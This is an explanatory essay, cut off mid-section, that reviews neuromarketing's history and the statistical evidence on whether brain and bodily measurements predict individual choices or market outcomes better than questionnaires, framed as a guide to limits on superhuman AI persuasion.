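# What neuromarketing's track record suggests about limits on superhuman persuasion

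## What is neuromarketing, and what would it mean for it to beat a questionnaire?

Neuromarketing is the use of brain and bodily measurements to study and predict how people respond to products and advertising. A firm shows volunteers a commercial, package or film trailer, records blood flow in their brains, electrical activity at their scalps, heart rate, sweat or eye movements, and then advises a client on what is likely to sell. Academics who use the same instruments usually call their work consumer neuroscience. Nemorin and Gandy (2017), in *Exploring Neuromarketing and Its Reliance on Remote Sensing*, distinguish the two by purpose, with academics trying to explain behaviour and neuromarketers trying to raise demand for their clients' products. Much of the public evidence comes from academics, because the firms rarely publish rigorous tests of their methods.

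Neuromarketing interests people who forecast what artificial intelligence will be able to do because it is a long-running commercial attempt to gain influence from brain and body data. One worry about advanced AI is superhuman persuasion, meaning the ability to change beliefs or behaviour more than skilled human persuaders can under the same conditions, including the same audience, topic, time and knowledge of the listener. A system that only writes more messages, or cheaper ones, does not meet this definition, although it could still sway many people. Part of the worry is that an AI able to read a listener's pulse or brain activity might learn things that no salesperson can see. Neuromarketing firms have offered advertisers something close to that advantage for more than two decades.

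### From motivation research to the "buy button"

Long before they had brain scanners, advertisers looked for ways to learn about consumers without relying on what people said about themselves. Nemorin and Gandy trace this effort to the 1950s, when the writer Vance Packard described agencies that used psychology to probe consumers' minds. In the 1960s, researchers tried to predict sales from how much people's pupils widened, but later reviewers doubted the method's reliability. The British neuroscientist Gemma Calvert founded Neurosense, by most accounts the first neuromarketing agency, in 1999. The word "neuromarketing" came into use around 2002, when American companies such as BrightHouse and SalesBrain began selling research and advice under that name.

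BrightHouse, in Atlanta, drew most of the attention. Bleifuss's *Neuromarketeers* quotes the company's website, which advertised patterns of brain activity that "reveal how a consumer is actually evaluating a product". The word "actually" reflects the company's premise that people cannot or will not report their real preferences, and that brain activity shows them more accurately. Adam Koval, a BrightHouse executive, went further and spoke of "getting customers to behave the way they want them to behave". ABC News' *Finding the 'Buy Button'* quotes him alongside the company's president, Bill Miller, who flatly denied that the brain contains a buy button. Commercial Alert, a group that opposes the commercialisation of American life, asked a federal office to investigate.

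In October 2003 the New York Times described the neuroscience wing at Emory's hospital as the epicentre of the neuromarketing world. According to Emory University, the research behind the alarm was one study of 13 volunteers, for which BrightHouse had paid $4,800. The psychiatry professor Clint Kilts and a colleague asked the volunteers to rate pictures of 100 objects (vegetables, cars, dogs, celebrities) from −5 to +5, then scanned them while they looked at the objects they most liked and disliked. Liked objects raised activity in areas associated with reward and in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in weighing value and in thinking about oneself and others. The study could not have shown that a scan reveals more than a questionnaire, because the volunteers' own ratings determined which objects counted as liked. No one bought anything in the study, and it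 did not test whether a message could change what people buy. Kilts told ABC News that the scanner was a tool for observing and had no power to change behaviour.

The industry survived the episode. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, bought the brain-wave firm NeuroFocus in 2011 and the biometrics firm Innerscope in 2015, and by 2016 it was offering, on its website, a fuller view of the "non-conscious" side of consumer decisions. Around the same time, the Advertising Research Foundation organised two comparisons of vendors, Neuro 1 and Neuro 2, to help buyers judge what they were paying for. The vendors disagreed considerably about how individual advertisements performed and used different terms for what they were measuring. The evaluators, whom Nemorin and Gandy quote, concluded that the measures "do not reflect a common truth". This counts against the products sold at the time more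 than against brain data in general, but it means buyers could not judge a vendor's accuracy by its confidence.

### What the instruments record

The instruments differ so much in speed, reach and price that "brain and body data" is hardly one kind of thing.

| Instrument | What it records | Speed and precision | Cost and portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Blood-oxygen changes, an indirect sign of local brain activity | 1–10 seconds; 1–10 mm, including deep regions | About $1 million per tesla of magnet strength in 2010; the person lies still in a loud, narrow machine |
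| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Milliseconds; about 1 cm, and poor for deep regions | Under $10,000 for a simple set; wearable versions exist |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, usually on the palm | Seconds | Wristband or glove; heat, caffeine and movement disturb it |
| Heart rate | Timing of heartbeats | Seconds; variability needs minutes | Chest strap or smart watch |
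| Breathing | Rate and depth of breaths | Seconds | Chest belt |
| Gaze and pupil size | Where the eyes point, how wide the pupils are | Up to 1,000 readings a second | Desk-mounted tracker or special glasses |
| Facial movement | Expressions on video, or electrical activity in the smiling and frowning muscles | Fractions of a second | Any good camera, even a hidden one; electrodes need careful placement |

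fMRI works through a delay. When neurons become active they take up oxygen, and a few seconds later fresh blood more than makes up the loss; the scanner picks up the magnetic difference between blood that carries oxygen and blood that does not. So it copes badly with events a second apart in a commercial. Its advantage is depth. It can reach the nucleus accumbens, a small region in the ventral striatum whose activity rises when people anticipate reward, and which EEG can barely detect. The price of the machine is also the smaller part of the bill. University scanner time cost about $500 an hour in 2010, while staff and overheads made up at least three-quarters of the cost of an imaging project.

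None of these signals directly measures whether a person likes something. Skin conductance tracks arousal, or heightened alertness, which a delightful offer and an insulting one can both raise. Pupils widen for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures matched for intensity, and also with mental effort and in dim light. The heart slows briefly when something new catches a person's attention, whether or not they like it. Facial muscles are a better guide to pleasure and displeasure, but people also smile out of politeness, and electrodes on the cheek cannot distinguish a real smile from a false one.

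Interpreting brain scans raises the same difficulty, because it means inferring what a person is feeling from which brain region is active. This step is called reverse inference. In one count of published fMRI studies in the BrainMap database, 27 of the 68 studies with a reward task (40%) reported activity in the nucleus accumbens, compared with 59 of the 1,283 studies without one (under 5%). An analyst who starts out thinking a reward process is 50% likely should therefore raise that to about 90% on seeing this activity. But the result depends heavily on the 50% starting point. Reward tasks are uncommon in the database as a whole, and only 27 of the 86 studies that reported the activity (31%) had one.

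### What would count as a win

A marketer may not care what a signal means as long as it predicts a response, which can be individual or aggregate. An individual response is what one measured person chooses, believes or does. An aggregate response is what a large group of mostly unmeasured people does, such as how much they buy, click or donate. A method can predict one well and the other badly. Some of the field's most striking results come from neuroforecasting, which uses the average brain activity of a small group to forecast an aggregate response.

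The usual measure of success is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two quantities have no straight-line relation. Squaring it gives R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that a single predictor accounts for. When a model has several predictors, R-squared on the data used to fit it never falls when an analyst adds another predictor, even a useless one. Ten columns of random numbers, fitted to the sales of twenty products, will account for 10/19 of the variation on average, or 53%. Adjusted R-squared corrects for this. For n products and p predictors it equals 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), which reduces the 53% to zero.

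The correction accounts only for the predictors in the final model, not for those an analyst tried and dropped, and a brain scan offers thousands of locations to try. An out-of-sample test is a better safeguard. The analyst fixes the model, then applies it to people or products that weren't used to build it. This test also fails if there is data leakage, which means that information from the test data reaches the model during training, for instance because someone chose the brain region after looking at the data for all the products, including the test ones.

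A neuromarketing measure must also be compared with what the marketer already knows. In an invented example, a snack company has sales figures for twenty products, a survey score for each (how many people said they would buy it) and an average skin-conductance reading, which measures sweating, from a small panel. The survey correlates with sales at 0.8, accounting for 64% of the variation. Skin conductance correlates with sales at 0.6, accounting for 36%, which looks respectable on its own. The two measures correlate at 0.75, because the panel sweats a little more at the snacks people say they want.

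Adding the sweat reading to the survey model leaves R-squared at exactly 64% and lowers adjusted R-squared from 0.62 to 0.60. The sweat reading gets a weight of zero because its correlation with sales (0.6) is the product of its correlation with the survey (0.75) and the survey's correlation with sales (0.8). Among snacks with the same survey score, the ones that made people sweat sold no better. A company that already has the survey would do better to pay for a weaker predictor that is unrelated to it. A signal that correlates with sales at only 0.3 but not at all with the survey would raise R-squared to 73% and adjusted R-squared to 0.70.

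Statisticians call this gain incremental validity, meaning how much a measure improves a prediction that already uses the other available information. A neural measure could also beat a questionnaire by predicting better on its own, which would matter to a firm that had to choose between them. Few firms have to, because surveys are cheap. The comparison should also include cost. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Limits of Neuroscience in Business* sets three standards for any proxy: a large pool of data, independent replication and a favourable ratio of benefit to cost. It uses baseball as a model. A player's on-base percentage in the minor leagues correlates at 0.53 with the same figure in the majors, and collecting it costs next to nothing.

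### How good the questionnaire is

The standard commercial question about purchase intentions is some version of "How likely are you to purchase product x in the next y months?", with five possible answers from "definitely will" to "definitely will not". Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a study in which 70 to 90 percent of market-research clients said they regularly measured and used purchase intentions.

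The best-known estimate of how well intentions predict behaviour comes from *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), which reports an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies. This means that intentions account for 28% of the variance in behaviour, as McDermott (2016) notes. Meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) of particular behaviours find somewhat lower correlations. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* reports 0.45 for food choices, from 60 samples and 29,465 people. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports 0.41 for exercise, from 109 samples and 47,548 people. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that intentions accounted for 18 to 23% of the variance in earlier reviews.

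Even these modest numbers may overstate how well questionnaires predict behaviour. Many of the studies measured behaviour by asking people about it afterwards, and someone who said they planned to exercise has a motive to report having done so. Conner and Norman cite a review in which intention, together with people's sense of control over the behaviour, explained 31% of the variance in self-reported behaviour but only 20% in objectively measured behaviour. In another review, the equivalent figures for physical activity were 26% and 12%. Most of this research also concerns health, so it is only a rough guide to shopping.

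The correlation between intention and behavior also varies widely around the averages, from 0.04 to 0.77 among the exercise samples that Yang and colleagues collected. This is partly because some intentions are firmer than others. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation was 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady over time and 0.27 among people whose intentions shifted. It is therefore easier for a brain measure to beat a questionnaire that asks a vague question of people who have not made up their minds.

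Stated intentions predict aggregate responses better than the individual figures suggest. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) compared forecasts from intention surveys with a simple extrapolation of past sales in four data sets, three on car purchases in France and the United States and one on American wireless service. Each of four ways of turning intentions into a forecast beat the extrapolation in every data set, and an equal-weight average of the four had error rates about a third lower than the extrapolation. A forecast of total sales can be accurate even when many individuals don't do what they said they would. In many surveys, most purchases come from people who had reported no plan to buy, because that group is so large, but a forecaster can allow for this if about the same fraction of them buys each year.

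An earlier study of cars and houses found buying intentions of little use, so the question is still open. Armstrong and colleagues also deliberately chose expensive or considered purchases, for which people have plans to report. A bodily signal seems most likely to beat a questionnaire on cheap, impulsive purchases such as chocolate bars, which few people plan a month ahead.

Intentions leave about three-quarters of the individual variation unexplained. Even a better instrument couldn't capture all of it, because some of it comes from events that happen after the measurement. Morwitz lists a lost job, a costly house repair and a crash among the reasons people fail to buy the car they meant to buy, or buy one they never planned on.

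### Predicting, choosing and persuading

Koval's boast about getting customers to behave treated three abilities as one, though each needs separate evidence. Prediction is forecasting a response. Message selection is using the forecast to pick a better message than one would otherwise have sent. Influence is the change the message makes, compared with what the same people would have believed or done without it. A charity might forecast perfectly how much each of ten appeals will raise, but if all ten would raise the same amount, the forecast can't help it pick a better one. It might also pick the appeal that raises the most and still have no influence, because the donors would have given anyway. Measuring influence takes an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the message or not.

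In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran gathered 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment strengthened people's intentions, and looked at what those people then did. Intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36, so behaviour changed roughly half as much as intentions. In exercise experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15.

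The loss is close to what the correlation implies (0.66 × 0.53 = 0.35), though psychologists often present these results as a disappointment. Intention therefore appears to affect behaviour as well as predict it. It took random assignment to find that out, and there is no reason to assume that changing sweat or blood flow would also change behaviour. A sudden loud noise, for example, very reliably raises skin conductance without making people buy anything.

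## How well do brain measures predict what one person will choose or do?

Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, had people shop inside an fMRI machine to find out whether a brain scan can predict a purchase. Each volunteer saw 80 products over two sessions and had $20 to spend in each session. A product appeared on the screen for four seconds, then with its price for another four, and the volunteer then had four seconds to press "yes" or "no". The two answers swapped sides at random so that volunteers could not prepare a button press in advance. At the end of each session, the researchers drew one trial at random, and a volunteer who had said yes in that trial paid the price and got the product. Prices were 75% below retail, and the 26 people in the final analysis bought about 30% of what they saw.

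Activity in three brain regions differed between purchases and refusals before anyone pressed a button. The nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to products that people went on to buy, starting when the product appeared. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the choice only once people saw the price, and it rose with the gap between what a person was willing to pay and what the product cost. Activity in the right insula, which earlier studies had linked to the anticipation of pain, was lower before a purchase than before a refusal. In a follow-up with eight men, the researchers showed the price four seconds later and the prefrontal signal also came later, which is good evidence that the signal was a response to the price.

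So the scan does contain information about the coming choice, but it added very little to what people said. After leaving the scanner, the volunteers rated how much they wanted each product and what they would pay for it. Knutson and colleagues fitted three models to 3,909 decisions and compared their pseudo-R-squared, a counterpart of R-squared for yes-or-no outcomes. The ratings alone scored 0.528, brain activity alone scored 0.105, and the two together scored 0.533. The improvement was statistically significant, so the paper's summary is correct to describe brain activity as predicting purchases "above and beyond self-report variables". But with almost 4,000 decisions, a statistical test can detect an improvement far too small to interest a retailer.

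The comparison slightly favors the ratings over the brain measures, because people gave their ratings after making their choices, and someone who has just turned down a lamp has a reason to rate it low. Ratings collected beforehand might have predicted choices less well. But all three models also included a term for how readily each person bought things in general, so part of the 0.105 probably doesn't come from brain activity.

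The researchers also tested the brain data out of sample, predicting each decision from a model fitted to the others. They balanced each person's purchases and refusals so that guessing would be right half the time, and the model was right 60% of the time. They left the ratings out of this test because of when they had collected them. A rough comparison with questionnaires is possible if we assume two bell-shaped quantities, each split at its midpoint. On that assumption, 60% correct corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and the average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour corresponds to about 68% correct.

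In the same data, a person's earlier decision about a product was a much better predictor. Each product came up twice in a session, and the second time people bought 87% of the products they had bought before and refused 95% of those they had refused. The first decision would therefore predict the second correctly about 93% of the time. The two decisions were only minutes apart, which inflates this figure, but a shop that keeps records of its customers already has a similar predictor.

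### Acting on a health message

Health researchers have tried to predict who will change their habits in the days or weeks after a persuasive message. This is harder than predicting a purchase made seconds after someone sees a price, because more can happen in between. In *Predicting Persuasion-Induced Behavior Change From the Brain*, Emily Falk and colleagues (2010) scanned people as they viewed messages about sunscreen, then tracked their use of it over the following week. Activity in a preselected part of the medial prefrontal cortex correlated at 0.49 with the change in their sunscreen use. On average, it predicted 23% of the variance in that change beyond what attitudes and intentions predicted.

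This is a far larger gain than in the shopping experiment, but the sample was only 20 people, according to Research Live's *UCLA researchers ‘predict behaviour’ through neuroscience*. At that size, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.49 runs from about 0.06 to 0.77. Falk and her colleague Matthew Lieberman fitted their model to ten of the volunteers, tested it on the other ten, and simulated this for the more than 180,000 ways of dividing the group. Those repetitions don't make up for the small sample, because they all use the same 20 people.

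The questionnaire that the scan beat also predicted poorly, at least for this group. Lieberman told Research Live that the brain data correctly predicted what about three-quarters of the people would do, while their own statements did so for fewer than half, which is about as accurate as guessing. Intentions usually predict behaviour much better, so the 23% probably overstates what a scan would add to a better questionnaire.

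Later studies support a link between brain responses and behaviour, though a more complicated one. *Modulating the neural bases of persuasion* (Vezich, Katzman and colleagues, 2017) again found that prefrontal activity during sunscreen messages was associated with later use. The association was stronger among people who had not been using sunscreen. Messages about the benefits of sunscreen raised prefrontal activity more than messages about the harm of going without it. Falk and Lieberman co-authored the paper, so it was not an independent replication.

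Ahn, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline physical activity moderates brain-behaviour relationships in response to framed health messages*, pooled the raw data from four studies with a total of 240 people. The volunteers saw messages encouraging exercise while in a brain scanner, and pedometers or accelerometers, rather than self-reports, measured how much they moved in daily life. The analysis covered five brain regions involved in emotion, value and motivation. Inactive people became more active if these regions had responded strongly to messages about the benefits of exercise, while people who were already active increased their activity if the regions had responded strongly to messages about the risks of inactivity.

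The result for inactive people fits what Vezich and colleagues found among people who did not use sunscreen. It also makes a scan harder to use, because the same response to the same message means different things in different people. A persuader would have to know how active someone is before the brain data became informative, and a step counter can measure that without a scan. Analyses of this kind are also more likely to produce chance findings, since a pattern could turn up across five regions, two kinds of message and a range of activity levels.

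An even larger pooled analysis, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025), covers 16 fMRI datasets with 572 people and 739 messages on health, politics and marketing. The results fit the theory that people respond to a message based on the reward they expect and how socially relevant the message is. A sample this large makes a chance finding less likely, but it also makes it possible to detect links too weak to reveal much about any one person.

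These correlations don't show that the messages caused the change, since people who already planned to start running may have responded more strongly to a message about exercise.

### Predicting preferences from EEG

Most recent attempts to predict individual preferences for commercial purposes use EEG, the cheaper instrument. Telpaz, Webb and Levy (2015), in *Using EEG to predict consumers' future choices*, recorded people's brain waves as they looked at products, then had them choose between pairs of those products, so guessing would be right half the time. When people looked at products they later preferred, their EEG showed a larger N200 (a dip in voltage about 200 milliseconds after a picture appears) and a weaker theta rhythm (slow waves of roughly 4 to 7 cycles a second). The predictions were more accurate when the two products had produced very different EEG activity. One would expect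 this of a real signal, but it makes the method less useful to marketers, who often have to choose between two versions of nearly the same thing.

In *Machines learn neuromarketing*, Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues (2021) set out to test whether EEG improved on self-report. They list six earlier EEG studies of individual choice, including the one by Telpaz and colleagues, and none had tested this. Their 31 volunteers wore eight electrodes on their heads while watching commercials for six food products, three times each, between comedy sketches. The volunteers then filled in a standard advertising questionnaire and made 90 quick choices between pairs of the products, and the researchers gave them the product they had picked in one of those choices. The researchers used the choices to work out each person's ranking of the six products.

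The main test was to tell a person's favourite product from their least favourite, where chance is again 50%. The questionnaire got 64.4% right, EEG got 66.3%, and the two together got 68.5%. Of the studies here, this is the most direct evidence that a fairly cheap brain measure can add something to asking people. But the gain of four percentage points is fragile, because with only 62 products to classify it amounts to two or three more correct answers. The researchers also tried four kinds of model and reported the best result for each set of data, which favours models that did well by luck. Even with everything combined, they could not tell a person's third choice from their fourth. The questionnaire was again a weak baseline, since its main component correlated with people's rankings at only 0.3, compared with the average of 0.45 between intentions and food choices.

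Hakim and colleagues also report that EEG cut the error in predicting the full ranking by 20%, from 2.39 places to 1.91. But guessing third place for every product, with no knowledge of the volunteers, would have given a smaller error. Those guesses would be off by 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 places, which comes to 1.78 on the same measure (the square root of the average squared error). Random guessing gives about 2.4, so the questionnaire model, at 2.39, did no better than chance, and some of the improvement with EEG may have come from making fewer extreme guesses.

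Veillette, Heald and colleagues (2023), in *Single-trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes*, tried to predict people's choices from their first brain responses to a picture. Sixteen people looked at 91 pitches for films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and decided whether to give each one $15. The researchers' model used only the first 0.8 seconds of EEG after the picture appeared, before people had read any of the description. They measured success by the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", which is 0.5 by chance. This probability rose above chance 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared and peaked at 0.584 a little before half a second.

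Some trace of a decision shows up within about a tenth of a second, which is interesting for brain science. But 0.584 is a weak forecast, and the true figure is probably lower, because this is the highest value from a long series of models, one for each moment. Veillette and colleagues did not compare the EEG with people's own ratings of the pitches.

### Whether a model works on someone new

All of these accuracies depend on which data the researchers held back for testing. Suppose 20 people wear EEG caps and look at 40 products each. Ten keen shoppers say yes to 80% of the products, and ten reluctant ones say yes to 20%. Their brain waves contain no information about what they like, but each person's recording has a recognisable shape because skulls and cap fit vary.

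An analyst shuffles all 800 trials, trains a model on half of them and tests it on the rest. The model learns which shapes go with buying, so it predicts "yes" for the keen shoppers and "no" for the reluctant ones, and is right 80% of the time. It hasn't been trained on a 21st person's shape, so its accuracy for that person falls to 50%. The extra 30 points come from data leakage, because trials from the same people are in both the training and the test data.

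Information about products can leak in the same way. If almost everyone likes one product, a model can learn what brain activity looks like during that product's commercial and simply label it a favourite. Hakim and colleagues checked for this and found one such product, a candy with an average rank of 2.17 out of six. The other five products had average ranks close to one another.

| Study | Data held back for testing | Had the model seen the person? | Had the model seen the product or message? |
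|---|---|---|---|
| Knutson and colleagues | One purchase decision at a time | Yes | Yes, in other people's data |
| Berkman and colleagues | Ten of the 20 people | No | Yes |
| Hakim and colleagues | One commercial from each of six people | Yes | Yes, in other people's data |
| Veillette and colleagues | Half of the film pitches | Yes | No |

Recognising a person would not have helped prediction much in the shopping experiment, because the researchers had balanced each person's purchases and refusals. It would not have helped in Hakim and colleagues' study either, because each volunteer contributed one favourite and one least favourite. It could have helped in the Kickstarter study, where volunteers funded 21 of the 91 pitches on average, with a standard deviation of 15, so some funded far more than others. The model was trained on data from all of them, and part of the 0.584 could therefore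 come from recognising those who funded more pitches. Veillette and colleagues state that they did not design their test to assess new people.

Only the sunscreen study tested its model on people whose data had not been used to build it. Of the successful studies, it had the fewest trials and the largest effect. None of the four studies tested new people and new messages together, which is the situation a persuader faces when giving a stranger a new message.

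Training a model on the person it will be used on is legitimate if that is how it will work in practice. Someone who wears a headset every day could supply months of recordings, but the software would also need months of that person's choices to interpret them. Those choices would be a good predictor even without the brain data. A personal model should therefore be compared with a model that has the same history of choices but no brain data.

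### How much noise allows

Even a signal that perfectly reflected preference would predict imperfectly if the instrument were noisy. Psychologists measure noise by reliability, which is how closely a measure agrees with a repeat of itself, from 0 (pure noise) to 1. The correlation one observes between a brain measure and behaviour is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the brain measure × reliability of the behaviour measure).

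Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the highest correlation that anyone could expect to observe.

Hakim and colleagues showed each commercial three times, which allows a rough estimate of how much unreliable measurement limits prediction. From one viewing to another, the raw EEG measures correlated at between −0.11 and 0.27, which is close to useless. When the researchers ranked the six commercials against each other within each viewing, the correlations rose to between 0.33 and 0.62. Choices were more stable. In the shopping experiment, people's two answers about the same product correlated at 0.83. Together, these figures imply that the highest observable correlation between the ranked EEG measures and preference is between √(0.33 × 0.83) = 0.52 and √(0.62 × 0.83) = 0.72. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.26 to 0.36. These ceilings may be slightly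 too low, because some of the change between viewings is probably real, as people get bored of a commercial by the third time.

The same formula can be used to check results that look too good. The sunscreen study compared people with each other, so the relevant reliability is how consistently the same people would respond most strongly in a second scan. If that reliability were 0.8, and the researchers had measured sunscreen use perfectly, the observed correlation of 0.49 would imply a true correlation of 0.55, which is believable. If the reliability were 0.4, the implied correlation would be 0.77, and one small region's response to a few messages would account for about 60% of the differences in how people changed their habits. It would then be more reasonable to conclude that a sample of 20 had produced an overestimate.

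More effort can remove some of the noise, and because past measures had low reliability, their results understate what a better instrument could do. Averaging repeated viewings also helps. If single viewings correlate at 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75, and Hakim and colleagues found that each extra viewing reduced their prediction error. An advertiser can show a paid volunteer the same commercial three times, but it is much harder to repeat a remark three times in a conversation and get a fresh reaction each time. Averaging over people cancels noise in the same way, which is one reason a small panel might forecast a market better than it forecasts its own members' choices.

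## Can scans of a few dozen people forecast what a market will do?

If a few dozen volunteers share even a faint response to a product, researchers might forecast a whole market's response from their average response, without scanning anyone else.

Three early studies suggested that brain recordings from a small group could help forecast how a market would respond. In *A Neural Predictor of Cultural Popularity* (2012), Berns and Moore played songs by little-known artists to adolescents in an fMRI machine, then added up each song's sales over the next three years. The adolescents' ratings did not predict sales, but activity in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, did. In *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (2012), Falk, Berkman and Lieberman scanned smokers as they watched three television campaigns for a quitting hotline. Activity in the medial prefrontal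 cortex predicted how much each campaign increased calls, while the smokers' own forecasts did not. In *Brain Responses to Movie Trailers* (2015), Boksem and Smidts recorded viewers' brain activity with EEG. One brain rhythm improved predictions of which films a viewer preferred, and a faster one improved predictions of box-office takings, compared with using only what viewers said.

The hotline result is the easiest of these to get by luck. Three campaigns can finish in only six orders, so a measure unrelated to the calls would have a 17% chance of ranking them correctly. Scanning more smokers wouldn't change that. The number of songs, films or campaigns usually limits a market forecast, because each supplies only one outcome to check the forecast against.

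### Which documentaries would raise their money

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson ran a fuller test in *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017). They measured brain activity, opinions and real choices in the same people, then compared them with a market outcome that had not happened yet. Thirty volunteers with an average age of 23 each got $5 and considered 36 documentary projects that had recently appeared on Kickstarter. They saw each project's picture for two seconds and its description for six, then had four seconds to say whether to fund it. The researchers drew one of each volunteer's decisions at random and, if it was a yes, gave the volunteer's money to the project.

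After the scan, the volunteers rated how much they liked each project, how likely it was to reach its goal and how it had made them feel. When the real campaigns later closed, 18 of the 36 projects had reached their goals. In a replication with 32 new volunteers and another 36 projects, 14 of the projects did.

The table shows how often different statistical models were right. For the volunteers' own choices, guessing would be right half the time.

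| Information in the model | Volunteer's own choice | Kickstarter outcome | Kickstarter outcome, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What volunteers said or chose | 86.4% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 56.5% | 59.3% |

Volunteers' ratings predicted their own choices far better than their brain scans did, and adding the scans to the ratings did not help. But the scans predicted Kickstarter outcomes better than the volunteers' answers did. Projects that the volunteers funded more often did slightly worse on the site (r = −0.15), though a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Activity in the nucleus accumbens was higher for projects that later succeeded. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which had helped predict the volunteers' own choices, did not forecast the outcomes.

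The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. With 36 projects, 59.1% means about 21 correct forecasts, and a coin toss would do at least that well about one time in five. The paper reports a much lower p-value, 0.008, which is consistent with a test on 216 responses (a fifth of the 1,080 total) that counts each volunteer's response to each project separately. But thirty people's responses to one project share a single outcome, so they aren't thirty independent tests.

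In the replication, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 61.1% of the time, exactly the brain model's score. Genevsky and colleagues balanced the yeses and nos before predicting individual choices, but they do not mention doing so for the funding outcomes.

A better argument for the signal is that accumbens activity was significantly related to funding in both groups of volunteers, with p-values of about 0.03 each time. However, before fitting the model, the researchers looked for moments in the scan when activity differed between funded and unfunded projects, and used the activity at those moments. If a region had no such moment, they used its activity at all moments. This is a mild form of data leakage, because it favours any region whose activity happened to peak at the right time.

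The volunteers' ratings of their own feelings also fit the projects' outcomes about as well as the brain data did. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for each extra predictor, and lower is better. In the first study, the AIC was 52.1 for the brain regions and 53.5 for the ratings. In the replication, it was 47.5 for the brain regions and 47.3 for the ratings. Analysts usually treat gaps of less than 2 as negligible. The ratings would have been awkward to use, though, because the projects that excited the volunteers more tended to do worse.

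The type of picture was an even simpler predictor. The researchers had picked equal numbers of projects whose pictures showed faces, places or text, and 83% of the face projects were funded, compared with 50% of the text projects and 17% of the place projects. Predicting success for faces, failure for places and tossing a coin for text would have been right, on average, for 26 of the 36 projects, or 72%. The best brain model, which used activity from the whole brain, reached 67%. The picture rule was devised with the results already known, and the accumbens result held when the researchers controlled for the type of picture. Still, a test of what a scanner adds should first check how well the visible content of the advertisement predicts the outcome.

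### Why brain activity might forecast better than choices

Oddly, the brain activity that precedes a person's choices forecasts other people's choices better than the person's own choices do. Knutson's group favours an explanation based on the order in which a decision unfolds. In this account, a picture first produces a quick feeling of attraction or alarm, which shows up in the nucleus accumbens and the insula. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines this feeling with memories, money worries and other relevant considerations, and the result pushes the person towards a yes or a no. The timing in the Kickstarter study fits this sequence. Early in the presentation, activity in the accumbens already differed between the projects that people went on to fund and those they didn't, while activity in the prefrontal cortex differed only later.

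Suppose a group of people sees a pitch for a film about a sheepdog. Nearly all of them feel a moment of pleasure at the picture. Then one remembers that the rent is due, another has had enough of films about dogs, and a third grew up on a farm and is delighted. Their answers to the pitch will differ more than their first reactions did. A stranger on the internet will probably share that first pleasure but has no reason to share the worry about rent.

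Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, put this into a simple model. The value U that person i places on option o is

U(i, o) = shared value(o) + individual value(i, o).

A person's choice reflects the sum of a part shared by everyone and a part peculiar to that person. If accumbens activity mostly reflects the shared part, it will be a good guide to the market's choices even though it is a poor guide to one person's.

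The researchers give two reasons why choices might then forecast badly. Individual values add noise in a small sample, and they add bias if the sample differs from the market. Averaging over 30 people would remove most of the noise, even if the part of a valuation that people share accounts for only a tenth of the variation. Two people's valuations would then correlate at 0.1, and the average over n people would have a reliability of n × 0.1 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.1), which is 0.77 for 30 people. That average would correlate at √0.77 = 0.88 with the average of a huge market drawn from the same population.

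So for the volunteers' choices to forecast Kickstarter funding as badly as they did, the volunteers must have shared some difference from the funders. Students in their twenties might all like a film about surfing, for example, and scanning another hundred students would not remove that bias. Alternatively, success on Kickstarter might depend mostly on things other than a project's appeal, such as how much money its creator asked for and how many friends the creator has.

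The theory also requires people's accumbens responses to be more alike than their prefrontal responses. Genevsky and colleagues report agreement of 0.44 for the accumbens and 0.27 for the prefrontal cortex in the crowdfunding data, and 0.41 and 0.20 in a second experiment with videos. Only the accumbens figures are statistically significant, but that doesn't show they are significantly higher than the prefrontal ones.

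Judging by the accompanying test statistics, these numbers describe the reliability of the whole group's average. The averaging formula then implies that two individuals' accumbens responses to the same projects correlated at only about 0.02, and their prefrontal responses at about 0.01. Some of that disagreement reflects personal taste and some is scanner noise, but we can't tell how much from these numbers. Either way, a single person's scan contains almost no information about a market. *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity* reports similarly weak results from two studies, in which a reward-related pattern in a typical reader's brain accounted for 1% and 2% of the variation in how widely other people shared New York Times articles.

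### Forecasting the choices of 3,000 internet users

To test the theory, Genevsky and colleagues reused brain data from the Kickstarter replication and from an earlier experiment in which 33 people watched clips from YouTube science channels. They built new markets on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. In one, 2,956 people chose between pairs of the 36 film projects. In the other, 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of 32 videos and said whether they would keep watching.

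The researchers ranked the internet users by how closely they resembled the scanned volunteers in age, sex, education, employment and similar traits, then compared the quarter most like the volunteers with the quarter least like them. The table shows the share of variation in each market's preferences that each model accounted for (R-squared).

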